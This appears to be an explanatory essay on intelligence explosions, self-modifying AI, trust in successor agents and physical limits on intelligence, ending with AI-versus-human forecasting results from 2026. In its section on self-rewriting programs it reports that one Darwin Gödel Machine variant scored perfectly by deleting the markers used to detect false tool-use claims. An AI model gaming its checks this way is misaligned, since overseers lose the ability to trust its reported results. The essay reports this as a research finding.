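An AI may have another way to get this knowledge. Researchers can record every activation of a language model as it runs, which nobody can do with a brain, and an AI could study its own records with the same tools. It would still have to work out what billions of numbers meant, and any bias in its judgment could affect how it interpreted them.

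## What could a mind gain by modifying itself?

An AI that could trace its errors to their causes could also try to rewrite the parts responsible. Self-modification means changing one's own design or building a successor. People do very little of it, because they can study and practice but can't double the size of their brains or run their neurons faster. An AI can edit its own code, and the improved version can then look for further improvements. Many of the largest claims about superintelligence depend on this loop.

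### Good's argument

I. J. Good's case for an "intelligence explosion" fits into four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
3. So it can design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines are better designers still, so the process repeats and leaves human intelligence far behind.

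The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption. A machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even if every machine does improve on its designer, the total improvement may be small. Suppose the first machine scores 100, the second scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The next scores are 115 and 117.5, and no machine ever reaches 120. The first machine's hundredth successor would score 1,100 if every gain were 10 points, and about 1.4 million if every gain were 10 percent.

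Good's premises are compatible with all three series, although he thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether that is true depends on the returns to intelligence in designing minds.

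### A simple model of growth

The usual way to study these returns is to suppose that ability, A, grows at a rate that depends on how much ability there already is:

dA/dt = A^k

The exponent k says how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If A starts at 1, the time it takes to reach higher levels is:

| k | Growth | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1 million |
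|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady | 9 | 99 | 999,999 |
| ½ | Slower than exponential | 4.3 | 18 | 1,998 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.3 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 2 | Infinite at time 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |

When k is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into one unit of time, and A becomes infinite at t = 1. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and any k above 1 eventually leads to one.

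Economists have used similar equations for decades to describe technological progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by the research group Forethought, explains how they apply to AI. In a standard model, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, as well as on the level already reached:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β is above zero because people tend to find the easiest ideas first. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent of A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

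That changes if AI systems do the research. If A is how efficiently they use computing power, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. L therefore rises along with A, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. If the values are swapped, it is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. So the prediction can depend on a fairly small difference between two quantities that are hard to measure.

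This version of the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor rather than in intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use such models expect them to fit for a while and then fail, as exponential models of population growth do when food runs short.

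### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the central question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can use its thinking to get larger or faster hardware or better algorithms, which then increase how much thinking it can do. The question is how large that increase is each time.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

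The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew so slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this, so he could pull out the control rod a little at a time. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands minds nearly as well.

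He describes three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more work. For example, if the return on work is its base-10 logarithm, 1,000 units of work return 3, and adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the return only to 3.0013. In such a world, a million copies of John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one. An "intelligence combustion" would resemble the world economy, in which reinvestment produces steady exponential growth, and AI would gradually raise the growth rate. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI would improve itself severalfold before it had to wait for anything slow, such as the construction of a new chip factory.

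The fizzle argument relies on many search problems becoming exponentially harder as they grow. This is true of exhaustive search, but a better method can sometimes avoid the search, as in Ashby's problem with a thousand components.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion on the grounds that no one since the invention of farming has been able to use the gains from growth to build a better brain. Human history therefore shows growth with one of the most important inputs held fixed, and he concludes that an AI's growth should be faster. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend economic history, but that history can't show how large the returns to a better brain would be.

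Yudkowsky also notes that an intelligent agent looks for a way around whatever is slowing it down, unlike a pile of uranium bricks, which does nothing to counteract a control rod. If better chips took too long, the agent could work on better software or buy more computers.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. One of his arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence is always specialized and can't increase without limit on its own.

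In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky used coin tosses as an example. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, no method can predict the next toss better than chance. A simple rule from the 18th century estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 67 percent. The rule does well with any coin that has a constant bias, and hardly worse than guessing with a fair one. A person does better still because they also notice patterns such as strict alternation. The real world is full of patterns, so one mind can be better than another at nearly everything that actually comes up, and the theorem, though correct, has no bearing on whether AI can improve.

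Chollet's other arguments are harder to dismiss. He observed that no one can build an AI alone. Civilization does it, with books, computers and many thousands of people, and he saw no reason why a single AI should do better. Yudkowsky replied with a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of players who planned their moves together in an online forum. People combine their thinking poorly because they have to do it through speech and writing. However, a chess game is unusually hard to divide among many people. Research is much easier to divide, and it also requires computing time and experiments, which a more intelligent researcher would still need.

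Chollet also wrote that self-improving systems are common and never explode. Better robots help build better robots, and money earns more money, but he argued that something else always becomes the bottleneck. He cited science, which he thought had progressed at a steady pace for a century. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time. That refutes the claim that nothing grows exponentially, though part of the growth came from population growth, which the economists' models count separately.

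Yudkowsky broadly agreed that in recent decades many more scientists have produced only about as much progress as before, and he blamed human bureaucracies. His explanation may be right, but if each scientist now produces less, then ideas are getting harder to find, and an AI would have to find them in the same world.

The two also disagreed about how much brains limit progress in AI. Chollet thought they had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold. Both positions are guesses, but Chollet's is less plausible, because it implies that giving researchers a thousand years of thinking time each year would make no important difference.

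### The time each cycle takes

The equations so far assume that improvement is continuous. In practice, an AI developer makes a change, waits for the new system, and then starts again. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". It may be seconds for changing the program around a model, months for training a new model, and decades for developing a new way of making chips.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if k is 2, A starts at 1, and each cycle lasts one unit of time and adds A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast but finite, whereas the continuous equation reaches infinity by the end of the first cycle.

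If each cycle of self-improvement is shorter than the last, a mind could make unlimited gains in a finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, and any number of doublings takes less than four years in total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a singularity requires the cycle times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Each cycle's improvement can then be small, as long as the total improvement has no limit.

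Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero, so he considers a singularity harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He finds it plausible that progress will first speed up as AI takes over more of the work and shortens generation times, then continue at a fast exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Progress could level off well before it reaches the limits of intelligence, because of a shortage of training data or a flaw in the AI that began the process, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

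A mind that went from 1 to 3 million in five cycles would, for practical purposes, be as far ahead of us as one that reached a singularity, so the absence of a singularity is little reassurance. Ord says that even a constant tenfold speedup, with no explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

His analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognize. If some measure of ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the simple model would predict a singularity, but the same pattern could continue forever without one. Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the units. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. On the IQ scale based on effective compute, an exponential rise in compute would likewise appear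 as a straight line. So Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly and Yudkowsky's claim that economies grow exponentially may differ partly because they measured different things.

### Approving a successor

Good discussed only the first ultraintelligent machine, because machines would design the later ones and he couldn't guess what principles they would use. He called the first one the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Similarly, a machine that designs a successor more intelligent than itself must decide whether to switch it on without being able to predict exactly what it will do, which is the Vingean uncertainty that people face with Deep Blue.

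Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call an agent's reasoning about a more intelligent successor "Vingean reflection". The agent can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it needs general reasons to trust how the successor thinks. Since people use formal proofs for software that must not fail, such as autopilots, researchers began with agents that act only on what they can prove.

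Such an agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out this argument. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that if a system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can prove X.

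To see why, let X be "the plan is safe", and suppose the system can prove that if X is provable, X is true. The methods of the logician Kurt Gödel make it possible to write a sentence, L, that says "if L is provable, then the plan is safe". The system can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical.
2. Those two facts together imply that the plan is safe, so "the plan is safe" is provable as well.
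3. The system trusts its own proofs about the plan, so the plan is safe.
4. The system has now shown that if L is provable, the plan is safe. This is exactly what L says, so it has proved L.
5. Since it has proved L, it can prove that L is provable, and therefore that the plan is safe.

This argument works for any plan, so an agent that trusted its own proofs about every plan could prove all of them safe, including the dangerous ones. A consistent agent can therefore trust its proofs only about plans it can already prove safe. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* point out that this defeats the purpose, because the agent wanted to hand over the job of judging the plans.

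The difficulty can arise even when an agent doesn't build a smarter successor or change itself. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that can't trust its own reasoning should think its own continued existence is valuable.

### What the work on trust achieved

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a slightly weaker logic, which the parent can prove sound. But the agents then lose some reasoning power with each generation. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found to build an endless chain of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set level of power. But the abstract of their own paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, says the underlying puzzles are "only partially addressed".

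Trusting successors too easily causes a different failure. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to act. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that in their model, agents with simple designs either put a task off forever in this way or can't justify obviously safe rewrites. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the results at that point covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

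Real AI systems don't act on proofs, and reasoning with probabilities may avoid these obstacles. But Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same obstacles reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximizes its expected success will see no advantage in modifying itself. However, in one of their first proofs, they assume that the agent's individual decisions fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

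These results limit how certain a mind can be about its successors, but they don't prevent it from building good ones, just as people hire colleagues more able than themselves without proof that it will go well. A mind could also prove narrower things. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a program should accept changes to itself only if they come with proofs of particular properties. For example, a proof might show that the new version still records everything it does, which would be useful but wouldn't show that the new version was wise.

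### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would be an improvement. Useful proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, relies on tests instead. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round an agent examines tasks it has failed, changes its own code and attempts a set of programming problems. The system keeps a collection of working versions, including some that score poorly, and new versions can be built from any of them.

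After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 percent of the problems on one coding benchmark, up from 20 percent, and 31 percent on another, up from 14. It had given itself better editing tools and had learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents were better at improving agents.

However, the language model itself never changed, which probably limits how far such a process can go. Ord expects an agent that can redesign only the program around a fixed model to run out of improvements quickly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason these loops stall: the system represents itself too coarsely to predict how it will behave after a change, so better introspection would help.

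The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from later in 2025, addressed a weakness in the original method by choosing parents according to the success of their descendants. Its developers had found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. This is a small reason not to take Good's fourth step for granted, because being better at a task and being better at producing successors turned out to be somewhat different abilities.

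Tests can also mislead. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal was to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect false claims. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows mathematically that a system's true performance can fall while its score on a substitute measure rises, even if its goals never change. A mind that modified itself many times could become much worse this way, and it might not notice if it checked its work with the same measure.

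### How much AI research does AI do?

The larger loop, in which AI helps build its successors, already exists at the leading AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be biased, but the increase is large.

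The work left for people limits how much AI can speed up a project. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, the project would take 74 percent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent, it would be ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, when little was left for people to do. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, but coding is only one part of research. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists among common mistakes the belief that AI research is just programming.

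Google DeepMind's evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company credited an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Things may have changed in the weeks between, or he may have been speaking more loosely than the company did in its earlier findings, which were based on measurements.

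The clearest sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which records how well the company's models, after the first stage of training, predict company code they haven't seen. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard formulas relating error to computing power would suggest a slowdown.

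A change of that size is hard to explain as normal progress, and it came when AI was taking over much more of the research. But the figures don't show how much of it came from AI's contributions rather than from people's ideas, better data or more computing power. They also cover less than a year, and as Ord's analysis implies, a short period of faster growth can't show whether the exponent is above 1 or how long the acceleration will last.

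## What limits bind every mind, however intelligent?

Mathematics and physics limit what any mind can do, however much it improves itself. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how close humans already are to those limits. A superintelligence could do little better than the best people at tasks where human performance is already near the limit, but a limit a billion times beyond human performance will hardly matter in practice.

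### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every atom, and for which "nothing would be uncertain". Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why no real mind could come close. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast based on slightly wrong measurements soon becomes useless. If errors double in a fixed time T, the forecast remains useful for this long:

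Useful time = T × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten times the time it takes errors to double. If errors doubled every day, that would mean ten more days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more.

Weather simulations work well for a few days. After about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, they do worse than a guess based on the location's past weather. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days. The formula is probably too optimistic for weather, because errors in small features such as gusts double much faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there may be a limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted, however much measurements improve.

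In other systems the limit comes sooner. Suppose each bounce in a pinball machine multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. An error the width of an atom will exceed a centimeter after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would add only about nine bounces, even if quantum mechanics and the jiggling of atoms allowed it.

Chaos often leaves the averages predictable. Nobody can know whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence could probably find more such patterns than we have. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also change unpredictably.

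Control is often possible where long-range prediction isn't. The tilt of a broomstick balanced on end grows the way errors do in a chaotic system, doubling several times a second, though the broomstick itself isn't chaotic. Nobody could keep it upright for a minute using hand movements planned in advance, but many people can do it by watching the stick and correcting it. Sensitivity can even help, because a small push at the right time has large effects later. In the 1980s NASA used this to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left, past a comet. But control works only while the controller can keep measuring and pushing.

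Heninger and Johnson also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behavior unpredictable to any mind, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. But many kinds of manipulation don't need such precision. For example, a swindler who sends the same letter to a million people needs only a rough idea of how many will reply.

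### Hard computations

Many practical problems, such as planning delivery routes, are at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P differs from NP, as most experts suspect, no method can solve every case of such a problem exactly in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

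This limit would apply only to exact answers in the worst cases. Some large cases can still be solved exactly. People have found the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden and proved that no shorter one exists. For routes on a flat map, there are also methods that guarantee a result within 1 percent of the shortest without the exponential growth, which is close enough for most delivery companies.

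For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. A host might have a long list of demands, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl", and need to satisfy at least one of the three parts of each. If the host tosses a coin for each guest, all three parts of a demand will fail one time in eight, so on average the host will meet seven-eighths of the demands. In 1997 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that if P differs from NP, no efficient method can be guaranteed to beat seven-eighths by any fixed margin, even when some guest list would meet every demand. A superintelligence could still do better on the lists people write, which are rarely the worst possible.

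A limit on perfect performance also doesn't prevent one mind from being far better than another. Computer scientists have proved, without assuming anything about P and NP, that the time needed for perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. The chess program Stockfish doesn't play perfectly, but it still beats the best human players.

### Energy

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

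E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, and its hundred trillion or so synapses each pass on perhaps one signal a second. Each signal therefore uses about 70 million times the minimum energy for one bit, though a signal involves more than one bit.

A current AI chip uses roughly a trillionth of a joule for each arithmetic operation, a few hundred million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But each operation erases many bits, so chips have less room to improve than this ratio suggests, perhaps the factor of 100,000 estimated earlier.

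The limit falls in proportion to temperature and applies only to erasing information, so there are ways around it. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer could in principle avoid erasure by keeping enough intermediate results to run backward. Such a computer would need more memory and have to run slowly. A mind can also use more energy. Even at the brain's efficiency, a one-gigawatt power station could run 50 million human-level minds.

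### Missing information

If someone rolls two dice and tells you only that the total is 7, there are six equally likely pairs, and no amount of intelligence will let you name the right one more than one time in six. Information theory has a general rule for this:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is what you want to know (the pair), Y is the data you have (the total) and Z is any conclusion you draw from the data. I is the amount of information one of these contains about another. Identifying the pair takes 5.17 bits, and the total provides 3.27 on average. Thinking about the total can't produce the remaining 1.9 bits.

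The same rule limits forecasts. Suppose that, given all the available information, an event has a probability p, and a forecaster says f. The average squared error will be:

Average squared error = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which no reasoner can remove because the needed information is not available. If p is 70 percent, the irreducible error is 0.21. A forecast of 60 percent adds 0.01, and one of 90 percent adds 0.04.

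The event either happens or doesn't, so a forecaster never sees its probability, p. Someone whose average error is 0.22 can't tell from the results alone whether they could have avoided 0.01 of it or 0.10. The available information also depends on the forecaster, so a mind that reads more languages or builds better instruments can remove error that nobody else could.

### Is human intelligence already close to its maximum?

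Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible, has since suggested that intelligence has a maximum not far above ours. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio", roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. He compares raising this ratio to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. Chollet accepts that even very intelligent people aren't quite at the maximum. He also expects machines to have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

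A ratio of this kind must have a maximum, but the comparison with a ball doesn't show how close we are to it. If people already learn 80 percent of what they could from their experience, a perfect learner would learn only a quarter more, but if they learn 1 percent, it would learn a hundred times as much.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell replies that people may be near the maximum only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. He bases this on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is as irrelevant here as it was to Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion. But the claim is plausible without the theorem, since natural selection would not have favored skill at quantum chemistry.

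Towell's better argument concerns working memory. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and a notebook doesn't change this. Suppose you toss two coins and then place a third so that it shows heads only if the first two match. Any two of the three coins look unrelated, and the pattern appears only when you consider all three. In the same way, a mind that can consider seven things at a time could miss a pattern among eight. Checking every group of eight in a notebook of 500 measurements would mean checking about 90 quadrillion groups.

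Towell's example is protein folding, where thousands of interacting parts determine the shape. People had worked on the problem for decades before AlphaFold succeeded. Chollet could fairly answer that AlphaFold is one of our tools, but then most of the gain comes from the tool, and the limits of an unaided human mind don't limit what people can do with it.

Noah Smith makes a similar reply. He thinks there may be "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but that AI can still use. Human language seems to be an example, because linguists never reduced it to simple rules, yet AI now uses it fluently. Nobody knows whether economies or turbulent air have such laws or are just chaotic.

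### Filling the gaps between facts

The investor Clifford Sosin thinks the main limit is the supply of facts. In a passage quoted on Noahpinion, he writes that we have only a "thin scatter" of them and that reasoning fills the gaps. AI does extremely well in coding, mathematics and most administrative work because the known facts are a reliable guide to the missing ones and answers are easy to check. Living things, materials and economies are much less regular, so even a better reasoner still has to run experiments to learn about them. Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality* quotes Sosin's remark that the smallest thing that could perfectly simulate the universe is the universe itself.

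However, useful predictions rarely need a perfect simulation. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without knowing where each of the Moon's atoms is. There may also be many undiscovered connections between facts we already have. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others, which didn't mention fish oil, reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. As Sosin would expect, it took a trial to find out whether the idea worked. But Swanson got the idea only by reading, and a mind that had read all the medical literature might find many more.

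Neil Lawrence argues that beyond some point in the future, uncertainty dominates and more computing power doesn't help. Kaj Sotala, who quotes him in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, agrees that such limits exist but replies that this doesn't mean people are close to them.

Some limits on prediction are severe. Sotala cites a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein about the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. There was about one chance in eight that all three would be female, and the 20th century would then have been very different. Kahneman and Klein used this to explain why experts in a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had predicted distant political events no better than newspaper readers. But in Tetlock's later tournament, which identified the superforecasters, some people predicted events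 a few months ahead much better than others. The experts' failure was therefore a poor guide to how well anyone could predict over shorter periods.

Kahneman and Klein also note that some activities, such as poker and war, are very uncertain but still reward skill. A player with a 52 percent chance of winning each of 1,000 equal bets will finish ahead about nine times in ten. So even if most of the error in some field is irreducible, a mind that removes a little of the remaining error could gain a large advantage across many decisions.

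### A prediction about forecasting

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. They think speed matters a great deal in chess but not in most other activities. In many areas they expect the irreducible error to be high and human performance to be "essentially near that limit". Forecasting is the clearest test so far of whether people are near a limit, because everyone agrees that chance matters and the results are easy to score.

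Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that it wasn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as badly calibrated probabilities. This matters because half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained people came from less noise in their forecasts. If AI outperformed trained people by reducing noise further, Narayanan and Kapoor might say it had corrected a minor weakness, while others would call it better forecasting.

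The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. The best person in a village of 100 will usually be worse at a given skill than the best in a city of a million, who will be worse than the best in the world. If ability follows a bell curve, they will typically be about 2.5, 5 and more than 6 standard deviations above the mean. The best human performance therefore depends partly on population size, which doesn't affect the limit. The reply points out that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and someone in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters.

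This is a good argument against assuming that current record holders are at the limit, but it doesn't show how much room is left. Runners keep breaking records too, by smaller and smaller amounts. The AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room for improvement in forecasting.

### How AI did against people in 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to both people and AI systems. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. Partway through the summer contest, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that an AI would win it at 15 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had come first, second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. One man in Texas, Jeffrey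 Liang, built the winning system in less than 150 hours of work.

A single contest of this kind involves a lot of luck. Only two of the spring's top ten people were also in the summer's when Astral Codex Ten checked the standings. According to the Hindustan Times article, the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covers only four months.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. Each team's forecast combines those of its members, usually by taking the median, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. A team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 73 percent and the AI team 60 percent, the AI team would score about −20. Wilson (2026),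 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages:

| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap nearly disappeared within a year. The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant, but this doesn't prove the teams were equally good. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could really have been several points better.

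The best individual people were still slightly ahead. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and in the summer four did. In Metaculus's own analysis of the spring results, those nine had similar average scores, from 20.6 to 25.3, each with a margin of error of six to eight points. Such close scores could mean that they were near a ceiling, where nobody can get far ahead, but Metaculus had also selected them all for their skill, and people who read the same news and use similar methods will get similar scores with or without a ceiling.

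Another benchmark gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical adjustments.

Some of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market price. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems may simply be copying that price. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* reports that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price and none demonstrably beat it. This could be because the price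 is already close to the best possible forecast, or because most of the systems add little of their own.

### What would count as a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't clearly beat trained people has survived so far, since it allows for AI matching them. The AI Futures Project would also expect AI to reach the human level, but then to pass it. In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed watching whether AI levels off near the best people, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, or keeps improving, which would weaken it. He expected a decisive answer within two years. AI barely gained on the professionals between spring and summer, but a single season is too short to show that it has leveled off.

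A clear and lasting lead for AI on new geopolitical questions would refute the prediction. A small lead would take a long time to confirm, because the 99 questions in the spring comparison gave a margin of error of 3.6 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,300. The human team's tools also matter, since many forecasters now use AI for research. If the team can use the best AI systems, it should lose to them only when people make the AI's forecasts worse, as they often do with a chess program's moves.

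If AI does level off, it might have reached the limit, or it might just be copying market prices or repeating weaknesses in human reasoning. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that current systems have flaws that should be easy to fix, such as trouble reading some web pages, which suggests they aren't near their ceiling. If developers fix these flaws and scores don't improve, the case for a ceiling will be stronger.

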